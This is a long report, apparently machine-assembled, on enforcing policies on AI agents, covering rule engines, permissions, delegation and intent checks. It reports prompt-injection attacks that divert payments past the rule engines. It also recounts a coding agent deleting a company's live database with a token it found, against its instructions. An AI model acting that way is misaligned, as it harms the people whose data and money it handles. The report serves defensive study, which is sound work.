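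Eight trials failed, seven of them on a single task in which the rules blocked a cancellation. The policy allows cancellation on any of several grounds, such as a business-class ticket, a booking made within the past 24 hours, or insurance with a covered reason. The main error was requiring a covered reason for every cancellation, insured or not. The recordings used to test the translation contained only three attempted cancellations, and the judge had labelled all three as violations, so a rule that refused every cancellation would have matched the judge's labels just as well.

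The basic-economy rule in NOMOS also blocks changes that the policy allows. The policy lets these passengers change cabin if they keep their flights, but the same tool handles cabin and flight changes, so the rule blocks both. Yu and colleagues found four clear false refusals in the sample they examined. Their hand-written checker contained the same mistake, and when they compared it with the compiled rules on recorded runs, its results matched all 228 of the compiled rules' airline refusals, including wrong ones. They found the error only after they had a separate language model judge the refusals and then looked at the transcripts.

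### Violations with and without the engine

In the main test, Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight model small enough for a company to run on its own servers, played both agent and customer. The airline test had 50 tasks with five trials each, and the retail test had 114 tasks with four trials each. Yu and colleagues counted violations among state-changing calls, such as bookings and cancellations, using the hand-written checker instead of the rules the engine enforced. The checker had 16 rules for the airline and 11 for retail.

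| | Airline, no engine | Airline, NOMOS | Retail, no engine | Retail, NOMOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 250 | 250 | 456 | 456 |
| State-changing calls that reached the tools | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Violations | 234 (66.3%) | 3 (2.6%) | 188 (30.8%) | 40 (6.9%) |
| Calls refused | n/a | 226 | n/a | 208 |
| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |

These are large reductions. On the retail test, the agent made almost as many changes as before, so inaction does not explain its better compliance. On the airline test, it made only a third as many changes but completed more tasks, because an improper cancellation leaves the database in the wrong state and fails the task. The rise in the airline completion rate from 39.2% to 47.6% could be chance. The estimated probability of completing the same task three times in a row rose more clearly, from 23.0% to 37.0%.

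Much of the airline score seems to come from preventing changes, which the engine does well and the benchmark often rewards. With a second agent model, Llama 3.3 70B, the engine cut violations from 86.9% to 7.1% of state-changing calls and raised completed tasks from 22.8% to 46.8%. But the agent made only 28 state-changing calls in 250 runs with the engine in place. About 117 of those runs succeeded, so at least 89 succeeded without changing anything.

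What counts as a violation is also open to interpretation. The most common violation was acting without fresh consent. If one "yes" may cover a whole batch of announced changes, the rates without the engine fall to 36.8% for the airline and 13.6% for retail, compared with 2.6% and 5.3% with it. When Yu and colleagues had a frontier model review 160 calls, it agreed with the checker only about half the time. They traced 30 of the 77 disagreements over the encoded clauses to factual errors by the model and 43 to differences of interpretation, mostly about consent. The engine reduces violations under either reading of consent, but by less under the looser one.

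Two clauses that the compiled rules did not cover, on where refunds may go and on exchanging an item for itself, accounted for 21 of the 40 remaining retail violations. The compiler had extracted candidates from 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy. If a clause is missing from both the engine and the checker, the engine does not block calls that break it and the checker does not count them as violations, so the figures measure compliance only with the encoded clauses.

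FORGE blocks stronger agents less often but still improves their task success. Palumbo and colleagues ran the same benchmark with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. FORGE blocked at least one call in 68 of 600 airline trials, and average task success rose from 74.7% to 81.5%. On retail tasks, it rose only from 86.3% to 87.4%.

### An injected payment to a known payee

AgentDojo has no written policy, so Yu and colleagues wrote a one-page policy for its banking tasks. This policy compiled into three rules. The agent may send money only to a recipient whom the account holder has named or who appears in the account's history. A new password must come from the account holder. The agent may make only changes that the account holder has asked for in their own messages.

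The experiment ran each combination of 16 user tasks and 9 attacks twice, for 288 runs. The attacks succeeded 46.5% of the time without the engine and never with it. The agent was still fooled into attempting the call the attacker wanted in 122 runs, but the engine blocked the call every time. In a further 144 runs, the hidden text also claimed that the account holder had approved the change or already knew the payee, and none of those attacks succeeded either.

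In 8 of the 288 runs, however, the agent made a payment the user had not requested. All eight runs used the same attack, an instruction to send the attacker a payment whose description contains the bank account number of someone the user recently had pizza with. In seven of them the agent sent money to the pizza companion instead, and in the other it sent money to another past payee. The agent sent $710 in total across the eight runs. They count as failed attacks in AgentDojo because the attacker received nothing.

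Compare one of these payments with an honest one, in which the user has asked the agent to pay the companion back.

| Test | The user asked for the payment | Only the hidden text led to it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the recipient known? | Yes, from the history | Yes, from the history |
| Does the call set a password? | No | No |
| Does the payment count as requested? | Yes, because the recipient is known | Yes, because the recipient is known |
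| Verdict | Allow | Allow |

The third test should separate the two cases, but its code treats a payment as requested whenever the user has named the recipient or the recipient is in the history, so it repeats the first test. In the earlier example of the missing shelving, the checks had no record of whether the goods arrived, but here the engine had the user's messages and the condition made too little use of them.

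Yu and colleagues write that the policy permits these payments. The clause about recipients does permit them, but the clause about requested changes seems to forbid them. The compiled rule cites the second clause but enforces a weaker requirement. RESOLVE cannot detect this because it never checks whether a vocabulary entry means the same thing as the clause.

A rule that tied each payment to a request for that payment would close the gap, but they have not tested one. The sums can also be larger. With Llama as the agent, 11 of 140 runs diverted a total of $41,250 to past payees. Four payments of $10,000 came from a task in which the user had only asked a question.

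An attacker could also manipulate the transaction history by sending the user a small payment, and would then appear in the records as a known counterparty. AgentDojo's attacks cannot create transactions, so these tests do not measure that risk. Even without manipulation, the history shows only that the user has dealt with the payee before, which is weak evidence that a new payment is due.

### The cost to legitimate tasks

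With no attack, the agent's completion rate on banking tasks fell from 79.2% to 70.8%. The difference could be chance, since the test had only 48 runs per condition, but the rule clearly causes one kind of failure. When a user asks the agent to pay a bill saved as a file, and the payee's account number appears only in that file, the rule blocks the payment because it cannot distinguish that number from one planted by an attacker.

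The same kind of rule cut completed tasks on Slack from 90.5% to 14.3%. Users there ask for things like a summary of an article that a colleague has posted, which requires the agent to open a link the user never named. Completion fell less for office work, from 87.5% to 65.0%, and for travel, from 75.0% to 70.0%. The share of tasks a firm loses to this protection depends on how often its agents have to act on information they find while reading.

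*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) derives permissions from the user's task instead of a standing policy. In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The initial policy permits only a search for that email. To carry out the list, the agent must summarize recent mail and post the summary to the user's Slack account, so a language model proposes adding the tools for reading mail and posting messages. A solver, like the one behind Cedar Analysis, then checks whether the new policy permits any call that the old one did not. If so, the change needs approval; changes that only narrow the policy take effect automatically.

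One of the recent emails contains hidden text telling the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if the model follows this instruction and proposes adding the tool for sending email, the solver flags the expansion and the approver can refuse it. The solver's answer is exact, but it is the same for Alice's legitimate request and the attacker's, since both add permissions. The approver, which may be a person or an automatic setting, decides which one the task needs. In the AgentDojo tests, only 6% of updates required approval.

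Shi and colleagues report that Progent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. When Yu and colleagues ran Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with Gemma as both the agent and the policy writer, 5.6% of attacks succeeded. Twelve of the sixteen successful attacks came from two tasks in which the user asked the agent to pay a bill but didn't name the account, so a policy based on the user's words could not specify the recipient. These results come from a competitor using a small model, so they are better evidence of how Progent can fail than of how often it does.

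| System and tasks | Agent model | Attack success, without → with | Legitimate tasks completed, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOMOS, banking | Gemma 4 26B | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Progent, banking | Gemma 4 26B | 46.5% → 5.6% | 79.2% → 62.5% |
| NOMOS, Slack | Gemma 4 26B | 70.5% → 0.0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |
| FORGE, all four areas, strict policy | GPT-4o | 14.1% → 0.6% | 83.7% → 33.2% |
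| FORGE, all four areas, finer policy | GPT-4o | 14.1% → 0.9% | 83.7% → 62.5% |

The FORGE rows are not directly comparable with the others, because they use a different attack and the agent saw the user's request again after each batch of tool results. The strict FORGE policy blocks any consequential action once the agent has read untrusted material. The more detailed policy checks where each argument came from, so the agent may still email an address that the user supplied. The agent completed nearly twice as many tasks under the detailed policy as under the strict one, with about the same security.

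### Rules about earlier steps

Whether an email is safe to send may depend on what the agent read beforehand. FORGE therefore records every message, tool call and tool result, and links each to the later events it may have influenced. Before an action runs, FORGE follows the links backwards and checks everything it finds against the rules. One rule blocks an email to an outsider if the links lead back to both an untrusted document and a sensitive file, even through several intermediate steps.

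Palumbo and colleagues tested this rule on an agent that had to summarise a document containing hidden instructions. With only a prompt telling it not to leak secrets, the agent sent confidential merger plans to the attacker in all five trials. With FORGE, it leaked nothing in five trials and still completed a legitimate emailing task every time. The sample is very small, but the rule blocks the combination regardless of how the model has been manipulated.

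Rules can also depend on the order of steps. In a demonstration with a coding agent, FORGE blocked the agent from publishing code until a security scan had passed after the latest edit. The agent wrote a search function with a serious flaw, ran the ordinary tests, which passed, and tried to publish. FORGE blocked the attempt because the agent had not run a scan since the edit. The scan then found the flaw, the agent fixed it, and the next attempt succeeded. The rule went beyond a permission check by making the agent obtain evidence about the code, although that evidence is only as good as the scanner.

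Agents can also satisfy a rule about the order of steps with very little evidence. Palumbo and colleagues applied FORGE to a group of agents that research drug side effects and need a supervisor's approval before querying a US Food and Drug Administration database. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unapproved queries in 15 trials. With it they made none, and their answers were correct in all 15 trials either way. When FORGE blocked a query, its message told the agent to keep calling the registration tool until it received approval. The record therefore shows that approval came before the query, but gives little evidence that anyone considered whether the query was needed.

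Benchmarks that score the final result can miss violations of this kind. The retail policy forbids the agent to change an order's address after changing its items. In three runs without FORGE, the agent changed the address in a later turn and still received full marks, because the database ended up the same as if the agent had followed the rules. In another 17 runs, the agent looked up products before authenticating the customer, and 13 of those received full marks.

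### Clauses that a monitor can enforce

A monitor that watches a program run and stops it when necessary cannot enforce some policy clauses. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), the computer scientist Fred Schneider showed that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. These are requirements that a run breaks at some definite step, after which the breach cannot be repaired, however the run continues. The monitor enforces the policy by blocking that step.

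"Never refund more than $200" and "never publish code that has not passed a scan since the last edit" are both safety properties. The second depends on past events, which the monitor can record. "Answer every complaint" is not a safety property, because however long the agent has been silent, it might still answer. Adding a five-day deadline gives the breach a definite moment, but blocking an action on the fifth day does not produce a reply.

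Clauses about influence are hard to enforce because whether a secret affected an email depends on what the agent would have written without the secret, and a record of one run cannot show that. FORGE instead checks whether the agent had received the secret before it wrote the email, which the record does show. This check can be enforced, but it also blocks emails that the secret did not affect. Much of the strict policy's downside comes from this sort of caution.

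A clause may also be a safety property in principle but depend on something the monitor cannot observe. A refund for a parcel that did arrive breaks the retailer's policy at a definite step, but a monitor without courier records cannot detect the violation. The airline's policy requires the agent to list the details of a change before the customer agrees to it. Yu and colleagues' checker checks for the agreement but not the list, because they judged that a program could not check the list. A change can therefore count as compliant even if the customer agreed to an incomplete description. Rules enforced at tool calls also cannot block text that involves no tool call. One AgentDojo attack only gets the agent to recommend a particular hotel, and neither NOMOS nor FORGE can stop it.

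Other clauses go unenforced only because nobody encoded them. Both tau-squared-bench policies require the agent to make one tool call at a time, which a program could easily check. FORGE's rules omit this requirement, and the benchmark does not score it. In the airline trials, about 34% of the turns with tool calls contained more than one, with or without FORGE.

### Block rates in the hospital tests

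MedAgentBench tests agents that read and update simulated medical records. It has no safety policy, so Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Symbolic Guardrails for Domain-Specific Agents*, created one with 88 rules. GPT-5.2 wrote the first draft, which was expanded using a hazard analysis, so the policy does not come from a working hospital. They then hand-coded checks for 23 of the rules, and the agents violated none of those 23.

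Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, had a language model write Cedar policies from the same 88 rules. Cedar's tools checked the drafts for errors and contradictions, and a second model judged whether they matched the text. A third model transcribed some constraints from Hong and colleagues' program code, so not every rule in the final set came from the written policy. Mondl and colleagues report that their Cedar policies cover substantially more of the 88 rules than the hand-coded checks do.

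Mondl and colleagues tested the rules by replaying recorded runs and counting how many Cedar would have blocked. Among runs that had already gone through the hand-coded checks, the Cedar rules blocked 167 of 300 on ordinary tasks (55.7%) and 42 of 49 on tasks designed to provoke violations (85.7%). The researchers interpret the blocked runs as violating parts of the policy that the hand-coded checks had missed.

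That may be right, but a block rate can't establish it, because it measures only how often runs were blocked. Accuracy depends on how many of the blocked runs should have been blocked and how many of the allowed runs should have been allowed. Of the 300 ordinary runs, 86 tried to write something to a patient's record, and Cedar blocked 85 of them, or 98.8%. A rule forbidding all writes would have blocked all 86. If none of the 86 runs were proper, every block was correct, but if 40 were proper, at least 39 of the blocks were mistakes, and the block rate would be the same.

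The totals also do not fit Mondl and colleagues' statement that runs without a write cannot be blocked. Only 85 of the 167 blocked runs tried to write anything, so the other 82 apparently only read records or called no tools at all.

The block rates also cannot be compared with Hong and colleagues' violation rates to measure coverage, because the violation rates count breaches of 23 hand-coded rules, while the block rates count runs stopped by a different and larger set. Mondl and colleagues write that their block rate is consistently higher, but for agents using the benchmark's original tools it is lower, at 30.3% against 39.0%. If the Cedar rules covered everything in the hand-coded set and more, one would expect a higher block rate on the same runs.

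The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, require the agent to restate the patient's identity and to obtain confirmation before a write. In live use, an agent refused under these rules might ask for confirmation and continue, as agents often did under FORGE. A recording cannot show this because the recorded agent never received the refusal. Measuring Cedar's accuracy would require people who know the policy to label each attempted write as proper or improper, so that Cedar's decisions could be compared with their labels.

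## Entitlements and agents that act with valid permissions

After a gateway allows a tool call, the database or payment system behind it usually runs its own entitlement check. The institution must choose whether to check the entitlements of the agent or those of the employee using it. AWS's *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (August 2026) works through this choice for a company where sales and finance staff ask the same agent about customers. Sales staff may see contracts, pricing and the sales pipeline, while finance staff may see invoices, payment records and financial reports.

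### From the login token to the database

Suppose a salesperson asks the agent for a customer's contracts. When she logged in, the company's identity system read her department from her user record and wrote "Sales" into two digitally signed tokens. Nobody can change the department in a token without invalidating its signature.

The service that hosts the agent checks one of these tokens before any of the agent's code runs. It verifies the signature, issuer and expiry time, and rejects requests from anyone outside Sales and Finance. Staff from both departments pass this check, so a later check has to keep the two departments' records separate.

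The agent's own account cannot read the customer table. To read it, the agent sends the salesperson's other token to AWS's credential service, which verifies the token and returns a credential that is tagged "Sales" and lasts 15 minutes. Each department has its own part of the table, and AWS's access-control system allows a read only if that part's department matches the tag. If the agent requests Finance's invoices with this credential, the system refuses before the database returns anything.

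Traditionally, the agent instead gets an account that can read the whole table, and its code filters each query by department. While the filter works, the salesperson gets the same answers. But a bug or a prompt injection that removes the filter would expose every record. AWS's design leaves enforcement to the downstream service so that the same failure leads to a refusal.

AWS's example does not achieve this everywhere. For documents in a searchable knowledge base, the agent's code still adds the department filter, because the access-control system cannot require it. AWS suggests a separate knowledge base for each department where isolation matters more. Records in Salesforce, an outside service, are better protected. AWS's identity service exchanges proof of the salesperson's identity for a Salesforce token in her name, and Salesforce applies its own sharing rules to her.

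Passing on the user's identity also can't correct a mistake in her user record. If she moved from Finance to Sales in June and nobody updated her department, the identity system will still sign tokens in July that list her department as Finance, and the agent will let her see invoices.

### Borrowed permissions and separate accounts

The agent in this example acts with the permissions of whoever is using it, a method called on-behalf-of access. AWS describes the same method for SAP business software, which applies the user's own authorizations and logs each action under the user's name. The company can reuse the entitlements it already maintains for staff, but the agent may receive far more access than the task needs. A finance director who asks for a summary of one invoice gives the agent access to all of them. The log may also name her for an action that the agent chose and she never saw.

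BNY, the New York custody bank, gives agents their own accounts. In October 2025 its chief executive, Robin Vince, described a "digital employee" as a bundle of agents with a login and an email address, so that "it can essentially operate as a human would inside the environment" (Axios, *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"*, 2025). According to Rachel Lewis, who leads AI enablement in the bank's operations division, BNY has nearly 140 digital employees, each with an employee number and a human supervisor who assigns tasks and reviews the output. Her account appears in an article from Microsoft, one of BNY's suppliers.

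BNY's first digital employee built for payments has a single task. It reads the vendor's address on a cross-border payment, works out, for example, whether "York" is in the United Kingdom, South Africa or Western Australia, validates the country code and submits the corrected payment for a person to review. Lewis says that validations which used to take five or six minutes now take less than 30 seconds. According to Finextra's *BNY to give AI-powered 'digital employees' their own emails*, the bank also confines each instance to a narrow team to limit the information it can access.

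BNY is applying the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder listed alongside complete mediation. Under least privilege, every program and user has only the permissions the job needs. Separate accounts make this easier, because the bank can give the address-checking agent fewer permissions than any human on the payments team. They also keep the agent's actions distinct from a clerk's in the log. But the agent could still pick the wrong York, because its account permits it to change an address whether or not the correction is right. BNY therefore relies on the human reviewer to catch the error.

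### The confused deputy

A separate account creates a different risk if people with different permissions can use the same agent. Suppose the company in AWS's example gave its agent one account that could read both contracts and invoices. A salesperson who is not allowed to see invoices asks the agent for a customer's unpaid ones. The agent queries the database, which correctly applies the entitlement of the agent's account and returns the invoices. The salesperson has obtained them without stealing a password. Security researchers call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

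Passing on the salesperson's identity solves this problem, since the database then refuses her request. It doesn't help when the instruction comes from something the agent reads. Suppose a finance clerk asks for a summary of a supplier's email, and hidden text in the email tells the agent to send payment records to an outside address. The clerk is entitled to see those records, so the database lets the agent read them with the clerk's permissions.

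*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) treats this kind of leak as a confused-deputy problem that arises from combining actions, like Kaptein and colleagues' example of reading a database and then sending an email.

### The PocketOS database

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, and its hosting company, Railway, have both published accounts. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* identifies the agent as Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing routine work in staging, a copy of the system for testing, when it encountered a credential that didn't match. It then found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a Railway storage volume that held the live data. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove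 web domains. Railway's programming interface did not require confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds.

Railway's account agrees on the essentials. Writing for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that the request was properly authenticated, that the interface treated it like one from any script, and that nobody had told the agent to delete a database. Crane first had to restore a three-month-old backup and help customers rebuild their bookings from payment records and calendars. Railway later recovered the missing data, as Crane confirmed on 27 April in a post that Tom's Hardware reproduces.

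Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a weaker token. Crane wrote that every Railway token has full power over the account. According to Abdelwahab, Railway also offered tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, but its process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. Both may be partly right, because the narrower tokens, as Abdelwahab describes them, limit where the holder can act but not which operations it can perform there. A token limited to staging would have protected the live data. But PocketOS wanted the token for managing domains, and if those belonged to its live services, even a token limited to the live environment might have been able to delete the volume.

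The table shows what different tokens would have allowed. The last is hypothetical.

| Token in the file | Delete the live volume | Delete a staging volume |
|---|---|---|
| Whole account (the actual token) | Allowed | Allowed |
| Staging environment only | Refused | Allowed |
| Domain management only | Refused | Refused |

The PocketOS agent tried to solve a credential problem by deleting storage, which was a bad decision whatever token it held. Its token also allowed more than its job of managing domains required, and a domain-only token would have prevented the deletion. But an agent employed to manage a company's staging storage would need permission to delete volumes. It could delete one that a colleague was still using, and no entitlement suited to its job would prevent that.

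When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It also quoted an instruction it had been given not to run destructive commands. Crane is the only source for the agent's reply, and a model's later explanation is weak evidence of what caused its behaviour. The instruction matters more than the explanation because it did not prevent the deletion. Crane concludes that enforcement belongs in the token system and the programming interface, much as AWS argued for keeping AgentCore's gateway outside the agent's code.

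Railway has since changed its interface so that every deletion waits 48 hours and a customer can undo it, as was already the case on its website. This helps whether the token was too broad or the decision was bad, provided somebody notices in time, but it wouldn't recover a leaked file.

Abdelwahab also recommends a newer connection for agents, with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab's claim that an agent using it cannot "go rogue" is too strong, because the PocketOS agent bypassed Railway's safer routes by calling the underlying interface directly, and another agent could do the same if it found a suitable token on the user's machine.

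### The AWS interruption of December 2025

Amazon confirms that an interruption in December 2025 affected AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending, in one of its 39 regions. The *Financial Times* cited four unnamed people who linked the interruption to Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, according to The Decoder. Amazon disputes that AI was the cause and blames a misconfigured role, a named set of permissions that a person or program can take on. A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer was using a role with "broader permissions than expected".

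These statements establish that somebody had excess permission, but not that Kiro made the harmful change, so the case is much weaker evidence about agents than the PocketOS deletion. Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with manual work. The role would indeed have allowed the change whoever made it, but that doesn't show that an engineer working by hand would have made it.

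Amazon has since introduced mandatory peer review for "production access", meaning access to live systems. This checks the decision as well as the permission if a colleague reviews each change. But if the colleague reviews only who receives access, Amazon is granting entitlements more carefully, and a person with the right role could still make a bad change.

### Passing permissions between agents

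Agents can also get excess permissions when they delegate work to each other. Suppose a finance manager asks an agent for a report on overdue invoices, and the agent asks a second agent to read them. If the first agent passes on all its permissions, the second may also be able to send emails and edit supplier records. The token-exchange standard in AWS's Salesforce example can record a chain of who is acting for whom, but Muruaga points out that it doesn't calculate a narrower set of permissions at each step.

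Muruaga's design, called the Agentic Principal Chain, performs this calculation outside the agents. Each agent has a scope with four parts, written S = (R, A, D, X). R is the set of resources it may use, A the types of action it may take, and D the classes of data it may handle. X lists pairs of action types that must not both occur in one session. If an agent with scope S₁ delegates to an agent whose role has scope S₂, the second agent receives

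S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂).

When one agent delegates a task to another, the second agent may do only what both agents' scopes permit, and the prohibitions in both scopes apply to it. For instance, if the first agent may read invoices and send emails, and the second agent's role lets it read invoices and payroll, the second agent may only read invoices.

Limits such as a cap on irreversible actions also carry over, so a new agent doesn't start with a fresh allowance. Muruaga proves that under these rules the set of resources an agent can reach within its remaining budget never grows from one agent to the next. The proof allows the set to stay the same, so if an institution gives every agent the same broad role, the last agent in the chain may be able to do almost as much damage as the first.

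The list X deals with leaks that take two steps. If it pairs reading with sending data outside the company, an agent that has read a document can't send an outside email later in the session unless the person who started the session declared in advance that the task required both. Muruaga's rule is simpler than FORGE's tracing of influences because it needs only a record of the types of action so far, but it also blocks emails that have nothing to do with the document.

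### The Bounded Agents tests

Muruaga tested the design assuming that an attacker already controls the model. On AgentDojo, for each of 609 combinations of a user's task and an attack, the test software let the agent make one legitimate tool call and then inserted the attacker's call. The results therefore measure the enforcement and depend little on the model's own resistance. On a second benchmark, InjecAgent, a program checked whether the rules would allow the attacker's call, without running a model.

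| Type of attack | Success without enforcement | Success with enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the area | 0% |
| AgentDojo: destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo: manipulating records | 90.5% | 12.1% |
| InjecAgent: stealing data (544 cases) | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent: direct harm (510 cases) | 100% | 60.4% |

Eighteen of the 609 AgentDojo attacks succeeded despite enforcement. In 14 of them, the attacker's action counted as "writing", a type of action that the user's task also required. Twelve of these created calendar events and two altered scheduled payments. The other four attacks deleted files, and they succeeded because the list of prohibited pairs did not include reading and deleting.

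Muruaga writes that neither group reveals a core limitation. This is fair for the deletions, since an administrator can add the missing pair, although that would block some legitimate clean-up tasks unless the user declared them in advance. The claim is less convincing for the other 14. A finer list of action types could separate calendar events from payments, but a rule based on action type would still treat a meeting the user wants the same as one the attacker wants, because both are calendar events.

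The figure of 18 also depends on which attacks the benchmark contains. On InjecAgent, 308 of the 510 direct-harm attacks got through. Each was a single action within the agent's permissions, so there was no forbidden combination to detect. Muruaga treats such attacks as outside the design's scope and says they need a separate check on the contents of each call.

The protection against leaks depends heavily on people writing the lists correctly. When Muruaga removed one pair from X, the success rate of data theft on InjecAgent rose from 0% to 39.9%. On the Agent Security Bench benchmark, 60 of 200 stealthy attacks succeeded because two kinds of data-export tool had the label "write" instead of "send externally". Muruaga also confirms that an attacker can evade the list by reading in one session and sending in another, much as an agent could evade AgentCore's refund cap by opening new sessions.

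Enforcement also made the agent less useful. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of legitimate tasks completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the system refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved them. Muruaga designed both the system and the 23 adaptive attacks used to test it, and all the tasks were synthetic. The zeros in the table are good evidence that the rules block the combinations they list, but attackers who adjust to refusals over many steps might find unlisted combinations.

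### Authorization by intent

Some security vendors now offer to check whether an action fits the agent's task as well as its permissions. Akeyless sells what it calls "intent based access control". According to Help Net Security's *Akeyless adds real-time enforcement for AI agents in production*, the product evaluates an agent's objectives and actions and blocks anything that exceeds its assigned task. For example, it would stop an agent asked to summarise sales data from deleting a database, even if the agent had permission to delete it. The announcement includes no error rates. Delinea makes a more modest claim in Biometric Update's *Runtime authorization becomes the next layer of AI agent security*. Its product compares each query or command with the customer's policy, then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person.

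Bhatia and Neuman (2026) argue in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* that talk of "verified" intent conflates whether an action follows the rules, such as a spending limit or a list of permitted files, with whether it is what the user wanted. A program can check that an action follows the rules beforehand and confirm it afterwards. But a system can only estimate what the user wanted, because intent has no formal definition and nobody can inspect the user's state of mind. Asking the user later doesn't settle it, because people judge an action partly by how it turned out and may accept something they never wanted.

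Bhatia and Neuman's main example is Verifiable Intent, a standard for purchases by agents that Mastercard and Google released in early 2026. It uses cryptography to bind a purchase to limits a person has authorized, such as the amount, the merchant and a time window. It also carries the person's open-ended instructions, but isn't presented as enforcing them cryptographically. Bhatia and Neuman consider the engineering sound but object to the name because it could lead an auditor to believe that somebody has verified what the customer wanted. If a customer authorizes up to £100 at a particular shop for "a quiet fan", the standard can prove that the agent spent £80 there, but not that the fan is quiet enough for her.

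Ordinary rules can handle much of what vendors call intent. An agent that summarises sales data only needs to read it, and with a read-only credential it couldn't delete the database whatever its objectives were. Muruaga's design also has a check called "intent binding", but it tests whether each action conforms to a list of resources and action types declared before the session. This check accounts for most of the reduction in destructive and manipulative attacks on AgentDojo. The 14 attacks that matched the type of the user's task passed it because their actions conformed to the declaration.

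Estimates of intent can still be useful where the rules have a gap. Crane clearly did not want his live database deleted, and a classifier that compared the deletion with the agent's task in staging might well have flagged it. Bhatia and Neuman's argument is stronger in close cases, such as an unexpected calendar event that the user might or might not welcome. They still want systems to estimate intent, but to report that estimate as uncertain and separately from the pass or fail result for the rules.

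The institution then has to decide how high the estimate must be before the agent may act. Bhatia and Neuman would base this mainly on whether the action can be reversed, so a system would require more confidence before deleting a volume than before drafting an email. But nobody can properly check whether estimates of 90% are right nine times out of ten, because there is no definitive record of what users intended. A very high threshold doesn't avoid the problem, because it produces constant requests for confirmation, which people learn to approve without reading.

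The estimate becomes less reliable when work passes to another company's agent, because that agent receives a score without the conversation behind it. It can accept the score unchecked or try to redo the assessment without the user's original words. The sender could include the conversation, but that might reveal private information. Bhatia and Neuman conclude that a bare score is worse than none if the recipient takes it at face value, because the lack of a score at least signals that the recipient has to make its own assessment.

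Bhatia and Neuman also point out that a correct refusal can still cause the user a loss. In their example, a user asks an agent to secure a flat. The agent pays a holding deposit, and the letting agency's agent then demands the user's full bank history and biometric identification. A security monitor rightly stops the process, but the user loses the deposit. A person handling the application could have negotiated, or accepted the intrusion to save the money. They propose that before stopping, the system should show the user what is complete, what is pending and what can't be undone, and let the user choose which loss to accept.

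For steps that can be reversed, Bhatia and Neuman want the permission itself to include undo instructions, so that another company's agent receives them along with the authority to act. But they worry that easy recovery could lead developers to relax the checks that come before it. On this view, a 48-hour undo like Railway's might encourage a firm to let its agents guess more often. They call this a hypothesis that nobody has yet measured in live systems, and suggest recording every reversal against the agent that caused it, even when the reversal leaves no damage.

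## Trading limits and the Citigroup order of May 2022

An entitlement can allow a trader to sell shares without limiting how many. Trading firms set those limits in rules engines, which check each order on its way to the exchange. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup Global Markets Limited, the bank's London broker, meant to sell shares worth $58 million but created an order for $444 billion. The firm's checks immediately blocked more than half of the order, but the firm still sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader cancelled the rest.

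Two UK regulators fined the firm, and each published an account in a *Final Notice* (2024). The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises conduct in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of large financial firms. A person typed the order, and conventional trading software checked it and sent it to market, with no language-model agent involved.

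### Limits and blocks

A pre-trade check compares an order with a number the firm set beforehand. The most common limit is on the order's notional value, which is the number of shares multiplied by the price. A limit on quantity counts only the shares, so it still works if the price is missing. Price limits block an order priced too far from the market, or suspend trading in a share whose price has moved too much. Another limit compares the order with the share's average daily volume, because selling a large part of a normal day's volume is likely to push the price down.

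Credit thresholds apply to a running total. If a broker sets a customer's threshold at $5 million and the customer sends six orders of $900,000 each, the broker's system accepts five and refuses the sixth. A refund policy that checks each request separately can't enforce a limit on the total.

A firm can apply a limit to each order or to a whole basket, which is a set of orders in different shares that a trader submits together. It also has to choose between a hard block, which the trader can't override, and a soft block, which the trader can. Soft blocks are useful because an unusually large order may be what a client asked for, but they work only if the trader reads the warning and reconsiders.

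### 58 million in the wrong field

The trader worked on the Delta One desk, which sells clients products that track shares or an index. The desk then trades the shares to offset its risk. The day was a UK bank holiday, and that morning the firm received a request to sell 24,800 lots of futures on a world share index. The trader decided to start by selling $58 million of European shares as a hedge. A spreadsheet tool for building baskets was unavailable, so the trader entered the order directly into PTE, the desk's order management system.

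PTE accepts the size of a basket in either of two fields. "Notional" takes an amount in dollars, and "Quantity" takes a number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into "Quantity". Each unit was worth $7,684.40, so PTE created 349 share orders in 13 countries with a total value of $444 billion. (Multiplying the two numbers gives nearly $446 billion; both regulators use the lower figure.)

The trader checked the size before continuing. One field on the screen normally multiplies the number of units by the previous day's closing price, but the data feed for that price was down and PTE used −1 instead. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, which was the number the trader had typed with a minus sign added. The trader was expecting to see 58 million and clicked "Execute". Several other fields showed the correct total, but the trader looked only at this one.

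### 711 warnings

At 08:56, PTE opened a window with 711 warnings, of which 65 were hard blocks and the rest soft. The window displayed 18 lines at a time and didn't require the trader to scroll. It offered two choices, "Cancel all" and "Override soft warnings". The trader overrode the soft warnings without reading the whole list.

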